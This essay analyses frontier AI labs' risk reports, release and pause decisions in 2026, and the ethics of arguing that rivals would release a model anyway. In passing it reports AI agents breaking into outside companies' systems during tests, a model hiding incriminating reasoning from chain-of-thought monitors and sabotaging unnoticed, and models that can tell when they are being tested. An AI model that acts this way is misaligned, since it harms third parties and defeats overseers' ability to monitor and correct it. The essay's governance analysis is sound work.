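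Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. At least 200 employees see the full text. The company must get an outside review if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review of any report, though that review may stay private. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They have 30 days to comment, so their review may arrive after the chief executive has decided. A separate annual review checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't assess the quality of its decisions.

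In a commentary on Anthropic's recent proposals, thezvi praises the risk reports for revealing things that embarrass the companies, but doubts that a law requiring such reports could keep less willing companies from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic already writes one framework to comply with California's law and another that it actually uses. He also reports that outside evaluators inside the labs have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

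To measure how much the twelve frameworks commit companies to, Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could do much better by adopting practices already in use. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

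These scores rate written commitments, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents, so a low score is weak evidence that a company is reckless. It is better evidence that outsiders can't predict what the company will do or tell whether it has kept its word, especially when a framework uses phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development. The scores also predate the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

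The US government has asked AI companies to accept more scrutiny, partly through agreements. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic and several other leading developers signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also encouraged the industry to admit embedded evaluators. Companies that police themselves or admit evaluators without a veto still decide what to release. Amodei would let regulators stop both the training and the release of a model that fails safety requirements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

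The frameworks consider third parties as potential victims. Anthropic aims for its models to do more good than harm "from the perspective of the world at large", which includes people who never use them. But this standard adds up the effects on everyone, so a large enough benefit to users could outweigh a grave injury to someone like Jeb, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to ask whether he would be compensated. The frameworks let experts, employees and directors comment on a decision, but they give no role to people whose only connection with the model is that it might hurt them.

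### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model could, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive work.

Anthropic explains in the card that the same skills are useful to defenders and attackers. If the partners get the model first, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. This reasoning accounts for third parties, because most of the people who benefit from a repaired browser will never use the model. How much they benefit depends on how quickly the partners publish repairs and everyone else installs them. A hospital with old software from a company outside the programme benefits much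 less from the head start and has no say in who the partners are.

According to a footnote in the card, the decision did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy presumably didn't require any of this because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. For the dangers the policy does cover, the company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It thought this would be true of new biological and chemical weapons even with a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

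So the company's leaders were more careful than their policy required, which is to their credit. But they could have released the model to everyone without breaking the policy, and outsiders had no commitment to rely on. A framework that doesn't cover the main reason for withholding a model needs another threshold.

Anthropic later released a more advanced model in two forms, according to its system card. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. This restricted access, like OpenAI's access programme for security teams, is closer to Mill's doctor's certificate than to his register of poison sales.

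### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in the summer and made its model more widely available. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached it. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a test in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a web file. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September.

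OpenAI's framework allows it to release a model it has rated Critical, but requires stronger safeguards. Whether the release was consistent with the framework therefore depends on whether those safeguards were good enough. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It also monitored the model's reasoning and actions during tool use so it could stop an agent that exceeded its instructions.

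OpenAI let ordinary users apply GPT-6 Astra to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but blocked more advanced work such as writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got access to the advanced functions, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to other defenders through its Daybreak programme. The company warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Paying customers would thus be inconvenienced to protect strangers, which is right if the alternative is to leave those strangers exposed.

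The evidence for the safeguards is encouraging but incomplete. In a set of tests where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts the failures from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, the chance that Astra refused ten in a row would be

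0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41,

so a persistent attacker would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards might catch an attacker who gets past the model. The calculation does show why the company needs those other layers, and why it has to notice people who keep trying.

One of these layers has become less reliable. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. In effect, the company was relying more on the argument that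 the model won't try to break restrictions, while the argument that monitors would catch it was getting weaker.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But it published the full system card on the day of the release, so most outsiders could check the reasoning only once the model was already in use. A week's notice would have been short compared with the delays the company had already accepted. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. So objections from inside the company can stop a release.

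### What a clean test result can show

Häggström complained that OpenAI released GPT-4 after a risk assessment that called for more research. Tests have improved much since 2023, but the problem of deciding whether to release a model when the results are inconclusive has, if anything, become worse.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it couldn't solve its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests. A model that misbehaves with probability 3/n on each test has roughly a 5 percent chance of completing n tests without misbehaving. So a thousand clean tests are good evidence that the rate is below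 about three in a thousand. A developer would need about three billion clean tests to show in the same way that an agent misbehaves less than once in a billion runs.

Anthropic's experience suggests that tests could easily miss a problem of this kind. According to KTVU, the company reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. If each break-in happened in a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that ran a thousand tests would have a 98 percent chance of seeing no break-ins.

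These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but it may not, because some models can detect that they are being tested. On 9 September, OpenAI made useful clarifications to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), though the model had already been out for six days. The revised card explains more fully how OpenAI's tests related to the model's training, and stresses that an absence of failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

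Anthropic was similarly frank about its evaluation of Mythos Preview. The model scored so high on many of the company's most objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Staff had to rely more on trends and on colleagues' impressions, which Anthropic describes as "inherently subjective". Late in the evaluation, the company also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It still judged the catastrophic risk to be low.

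Developers have two reasonable replies to these doubts about testing. They add a safety margin and several layers of safeguards, so they don't rely on tests alone, and they monitor a model after release, so they can respond to problems the tests missed. Monitoring works well for a hosted model that starts sending fraudulent emails. It helps much less if the model has already given someone the missing step in a biological attack, and a developer that releases open weights may have nothing left to monitor. When tests are inconclusive, a developer should therefore be more willing to release a model whose failures it could notice and stop.

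### Use inside the company

A release decision can come too late to protect third parties, because developers run new models internally for months beforehand. OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test that led to it. This implies that the models were more dangerous to third parties during internal use than they would have been after release.

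Other developers have had similar failures. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Meta's Muse got into another company's systems in August because a contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured a test. Since this kind of harm can occur during testing, the people at risk can't protect themselves by watching for product launches. In Meta's case, the developer was also relying on its contractor's precautions.

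Sam Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for deployment, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not previously monitored all the training and other work in which its models used tools. It now monitors all such training and testing for models at least as capable as Sol, and any use of Astra with tools.

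The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, which is a lot to devote to other people's safety. But an agent can still do a lot in an hour. The July intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over five days, and at that average pace a model would take around 150 actions in an hour. OpenAI therefore also needs the stronger isolation it has started to introduce, so that an agent can't reach anyone else's computers while staff are investigating.

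Formal rules for internal use are still patchy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were not rated Critical. OpenAI's newer governance framework covers internal use only in some cases, mainly where a model might evade human oversight. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. This is better than publishing nothing, but the model may have been running for weeks by then.

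Before staff could widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model was likely to damage the company's own systems. This was the first time it had run such a check. The aim was to protect internal infrastructure, but a model that respects limits inside the company is also less likely to attack people outside it. OpenAI now requires models to pass a similar check before general internal use.

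### Anthropic's pause of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two decisions that many headlines treated as one. The release decision was to put off the general release of some frontier models that Anthropic had already built. The other was to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The company postponed those releases because its systems for detecting and preventing misuse weren't good enough, as Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also reports. That is the right sort of reason to give third parties, because it identifies the danger and implies what has to change before release. It would be a better reason if Anthropic had said in advance how good the systems must be, so that outsiders could tell whether it had met that standard before releasing the models.

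Amodei says the training delay is instead meant to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights, and that no incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees into safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

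Neither decision stops the company from using its existing models internally, and smaller research projects continue. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop others. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Two weeks gives staff some time to find problems, but it is short compared with the time companies took to notice this year's break-ins.

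Caution has not obviously hurt the company with investors. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, although many things move the price of a newly listed stock. But the company also has critics. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. thezvi objects that Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but doesn't explain why he believes it can (the question a safety case is supposed to answer), or why he would recognise the moment to stop.

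### Compared with putting a product on sale

A frontier model can break into a stranger's computer while its developer is still deciding whether to release it, so a safety check at release can come too late. Checking safety just before sale makes more sense for a product like a ladder, which can't hurt a stranger until it leaves the factory.

Releasing a hosted model is also less final than selling a physical product. A manufacturer sells everyone the same ladder and then loses control of it. OpenAI can offer most people a version of Astra that reviews code, give a few security researchers a version that writes exploits, and monitor how both groups use them. An all-or-nothing choice is therefore harder to defend to third parties when the developer could have released the useful part of a model and held back the dangerous part.

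Frontier developers set most of their release thresholds themselves, judge whether they have met them, and decide how much danger the benefits justify. Ladder manufacturers, by contrast, often have to meet standards that other people wrote, and they pay for injuries caused by defects. Frontier developers publish far more of their reasoning than most manufacturers do, and some of it is very candid, but it includes no promise to pay the people who get hurt if the judgement is wrong.

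Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding flaws in software. A court applying product law would have looked for a defect, such as a fault that makes a ladder dangerous, and might have found none.

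## The argument that others would release it anyway

Frontier developers sometimes defend releasing a dangerous model by pointing out that their rivals' models are just as dangerous. A ladder manufacturer can't defend a weak hinge this way, because a faulty ladder injures the person who climbs it, whatever ladders other people own. The argument is harder to dismiss for AI models, because if one company has already published a model that can help people make a virus, a second company that publishes a similar one may add very little danger.

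Someone who says that others would release it anyway may be making any of three claims:

- Replaceability: the release adds little harm, because people would face much the same danger without it.
- Prevention: the release stops a rival from doing something worse.
- Influence: a developer that takes part can make the rest of the industry more careful.

To support the replaceability argument, a developer has to predict what its rivals would do if it held back. For the prevention argument, it has to show that its release makes a more dangerous model less likely or less widely used, and for the influence argument, that other companies became more careful because of it. The replaceability and prevention arguments also conflict, since a developer whose rival would have released an equally dangerous model hasn't prevented anything worse.

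### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the probability of harm with a release minus the probability without it. Suppose a release carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, and there is a 90 percent chance that a rival would have imposed the same risk if the developer had held back. The marginal risk is

1% − (90% × 1%) = 0.1 percentage points,

or a tenth of the risk that the release carries.

This argument assumes that two releases are no more dangerous than one. That may be roughly true when the danger comes from making knowledge available, but it is false of agents that break into other people's systems. The break-ins by Anthropic's models did not prevent OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. If two releases each carried an independent risk of 1 percent, the total risk would be 1.99 percent, so the second would add 0.99 percentage points even if the first release were certain to happen.

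The calculation also leaves out scale and timing. Tools for making sexual deepfakes existed before Grok's image editor, but people would have been very unlikely to use them to make another 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. If a rival would have released its model a year later, the earlier release exposes people to an extra year of danger and gives defenders a year less to prepare.

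Suppose ten developers reason this way. Each thinks there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will release, so each calculates that its own release adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk and goes ahead. The public then faces the full 1 percent risk, which would have been zero if all ten had held back.

If the nine rivals decide independently, each needs only a 23 percent chance of releasing for the probability that at least one does to reach 90 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, that probability is 99.8 percent, and every developer counts about 0.002 points. All ten counts add up to about a fiftieth of the danger people face. The developers' predictions are also partly self-fulfilling, because each company is one of the rivals the others are worried about.

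A developer's restraint can change what its rivals do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If holding back reduced the chance of a rival's release from 90 percent to 50 percent, the marginal risk in the first example would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 points. A developer therefore has to estimate how likely its rivals would be to release if it held back.

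### Open weights and the choice of baseline

People who defend open weights on grounds of liberty often add that publication makes little difference to attackers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a careful way to test this claim. Analysts would first establish how much danger people already face from existing technology, such as web search, and what defences they have, then estimate how much an open model adds to that danger.

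It is sensible to compare a model's risks with those of what is already available, because otherwise a critic could blame the model for repeating what is in any textbook. The comparison works best when an equivalent model's weights are already public, because nobody can recall them and so it doesn't depend on predicting what a rival might do. A hosted model is a poor baseline for open weights even if it has the same capabilities, since its developer can repair it or switch it off.

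The baseline for comparison also rises with each release. If each release makes an attack 10 percent more likely than it was before, every developer can truthfully say that it added only a little risk. After twenty releases, the attack is about 6.7 times as likely (1.1²⁰). OpenAI avoids this problem for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's framework commits the company to stopping development if safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would do so uniquely, so under a rule like this both companies could continue.

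### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but on 1 September it still referred readers to the April 2025 version when it rated Astra.

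Anthropic had a similar clause in the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Under that clause, if another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In February 2026 it also dropped its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports Anthropic's reason: if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry, making everyone less safe.

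Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if each measures its risk against the others'. OpenAI's conditions limit this, especially the promise of a public announcement, which would let outsiders object. But the least careful company still determines how far the others may go. If a rival's safeguards stopped half of all attacks, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 99 percent of attacks to stopping 60 percent and still be more protective than the rival. It might conclude that this added little risk, since attackers could use the rival's model anyway. If the rival later repaired its safeguards, attackers would have a reason to switch to OpenAI's model.

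### What people do together

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit steals one person's meal. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that he did nobody any noticeable harm. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's share of the harm even when it is too small to perceive.

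The excuse that someone else would do it is a little different, because each developer's release might cause the disaster by itself. Glover accepts that this excuse, if true, has real force for people who judge acts by their results. Even then, refusing may have side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse.

Derek Parfit gave a more direct answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither does wrong. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He identified the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which in the example with ten developers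 is all ten.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own contribution made a difference. This applies well to the staff of one company, who are working on the same project, but less well to rival companies, which would each prefer the others to fail. Parfit's account doesn't require the companies to share an aim.

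### Does the victim still have a complaint?

Suppose a rival airline would have flown the same route if the plane over Jeb's farm had stayed on the ground, and debris from the rival's plane would have severed his arm. Under Nozick's definition of full compensation, the first airline must leave Jeb no worse off than if its plane had never flown. Since he would have lost the arm anyway, it would owe him nothing. The rival would owe him nothing either, because its plane never flew, so Jeb would go uncompensated because a second company was also willing to endanger him.

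That can't be right, because the baseline for compensation should be how Jeb would have fared if nobody had wronged him. Courts have reached much the same result. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire, which merged with another and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, but Wisconsin's supreme court held the railway liable for the whole loss.

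A third party harmed by an AI system still has a complaint against its developer, even if other companies would have released the same model. But if nine others would release it, stopping only one developer would do little to protect her, which is a reason to want a rule that binds all ten.

A company that argues others would release a similar system anyway can tell a third party only that she would have been in just as much danger without its release. If a careful company's release prevents something worse and so lowers her chance of being hurt, the company can give her a reason she might accept, because the release improves her own prospects.

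### The careful chemist

In a 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, a chemist who badly needs work, could get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes the research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it with more enthusiasm. Williams thought that utilitarians were too quick to tell George to take the job, because they ignored his integrity. The people those weapons might kill would probably care less about his integrity and prefer that he take the job and slow the research.

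George fills a post that exists anyway. A company that sets out to be the careful one adds another laboratory, and whether this helps depends on how the others respond. Imagine a coding agent that breaks into strangers' systems four times a year for every million users. It has 100 million users, so it causes 400 break-ins. A careful rival, whose agent does this once a year per million, launches and takes 60 million of those users. The total falls to

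(40 × 4) + (60 × 1) = 220.

For the total to get back to 400, the careful company would have to attract another 180 million people who had never used an agent. But if the first company reacts by skipping tests, and its rate rises from four to nine, the total becomes 360 + 60 = 420, and the careful launch has made things worse. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI similarly cut short its safety evaluation to launch before Google.

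The argument that releasing a safer model prevents harm is weaker when the danger is deliberate misuse. Ordinary users may switch to a safer product, but a person who wants help with a pathogen will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. A careful developer can help by giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or by persuading its rivals to improve their safeguards.

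### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei relies much more on prevention and influence than on replaceability. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He describes Anthropic's course as a middle way, in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, and so gets others to compete on safety.

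Amodei calls this a race to the top. In the November essay, published with the news of Anthropic's pause, he distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to help spread it: "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes that by working this way, Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist.

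Amodei acknowledges the main difficulty with the race to the top. The strategy works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

By September he had also concluded that one company's care wasn't enough. He worried that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed outside evaluators with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Prothom Alo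 reports that he would limit any slowdown to the lead American companies have over Chinese ones.

These proposals weaken the claim that others would go ahead regardless, at least for American companies. Musk and Altman said they agreed with Amodei, and in July more than 1,000 people in the industry, including Amodei, had asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. If each of the leading companies would slow down provided the others did, their main obstacle is the lack of an agreement. They can't fix this entirely on their own, since Amodei thinks some forms of cooperation would need an exemption from antitrust law, and Chinese developers would still have to be persuaded or restrained. But a company that cites its rivals' behaviour as a reason to release should do what it can to get that agreement.

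thezvi objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. It is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the race on safety, and it encourages other companies to join both. He thinks this is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's safety practices fall far short of what is needed, especially as Amodei admits that a company can still influence the others from second place. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could give its rivals a false idea of what candidates care about.

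He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. The answer would help show how much Amodei's case depends on the argument about rivals. Someone who builds dangerous AI only because others would build it anyway should welcome a ban that reliably stopped them all. But the behaviour of rivals is only part of Amodei's case. He calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely.

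### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes closer to relying entirely on what others would do. In 2025 he explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude. He thought this technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that its medical and economic benefits did not justify the danger at the current level of understanding. The only viable justification he could see for trying to build it was that somebody else might do so instead.

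Carlsmith supports a well-designed global restriction on superintelligence until people understand much better how to make it safe. Without such a restriction, he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can publish safety research on the most advanced models, set an example and give credible warnings. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he admits that this comparison could be misleading, since Anthropic may have intensified the race and its staff would be doing something else if it didn't exist.

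He also considers the objection that each company should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow, which would mean not racing. He replies that some developers appear determined to continue whatever others do, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't be part of a shared policy. This fairly answers the demand that Anthropic close down by itself, but Anthropic would still belong to Parfit's group because it would still be helping to create the danger.

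Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic is easier to justify than the company's existence because, like George, he was choosing whether to take a post at a laboratory that would continue without him. He says that his work there could be good even if the company did more harm than good overall. He thinks Anthropic may reach a point where it should drop out of the race, and he isn't confident that it would. He is also wary of any argument for the company that depends on it making crippling commercial sacrifices.

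### The resignations of September 2026

Others at the same companies drew the opposite conclusion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In the thread, quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a "hubristic gamble" and argued that a company would need extraordinary confidence that it had no better option before taking such a gamble.

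Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that competition would eventually force it to, and that people would use an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. His resignation is therefore better evidence of how the staff reason than of any particular failure at Anthropic.

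Joe Benton, who had managed a safety team at Anthropic, left shortly before Coxon and explained why in September. According to Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*, he wrote that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He wanted to work from outside and called for companies to disclose their safety incidents and near misses.

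David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's launches, resigned around the end of the month. He argued that the company was rushing between launches without time to assess the risks properly, according to 444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026). He saw the attack on Hugging Face as typical of the risks of an industry that works too fast and too loosely. He thought the companies needed a different culture more than new rules. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted laboratories to operate like nuclear plants.

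Hubinger agreed publicly with Coxon about the danger and stayed at Anthropic. So the people who left and the people who stayed may agree about how likely a catastrophe is. They disagree about whether a careful person does more good inside a company or outside it, and whether the company has more influence on the race than the race has on it.

### Evidence that a participant lowers the total risk

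A developer that claims to lower the total risk has to count the harm it causes itself and any harm it causes by making its rivals hurry. Suppose its rivals would cause 100 expected deaths a year without it, and it would cause five itself. It must then reduce the deaths its rivals cause by more than five to lower the total. If its presence also makes them hurry, which adds ten expected deaths, it has to prevent more than 15.

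Amodei's story about recruits is evidence of influence, but it is the company's own account, and interest in a practice isn't the same as adopting it. The evidence would be stronger if a rival's records showed that it adopted a safeguard because of Anthropic, and if the rival then caused less harm. The best public example is probably the promise to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic made it first, and Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same", but the evaluators still haven't received all the access that the two companies promised. Competitors also influence Anthropic, which cited them when it dropped its pledge to halt.

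A fair test of Anthropic's influence would include practices it didn't lead on. For example, OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, which it can't have copied from Anthropic's current policy because that policy has none. If companies adopted new safeguards just as quickly when Anthropic had no part in them, its influence would look smaller than Amodei believes. Researchers would also need to check whether Anthropic's launches led rivals to launch earlier or shorten their testing.

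Developers who claim that others would release a similar system anyway could make the claim easier to check by publishing predictions. Before a release, a company would estimate how likely a rival was to release something equally dangerous within six months if the company held back, and what safeguards the rival would use. Outsiders could score the prediction only if the company did hold back, which is one reason to hold back occasionally.

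Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos Preview was an unplanned test of this argument. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had similar skills, to the public in September. That gave Anthropic's partners about five months in which they could repair software, and OpenAI blocked the most dangerous functions for ordinary users. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April on the ground that somebody else soon would, it would have underestimated how much difference its own release would make, even though its prediction about a rival was roughly right.
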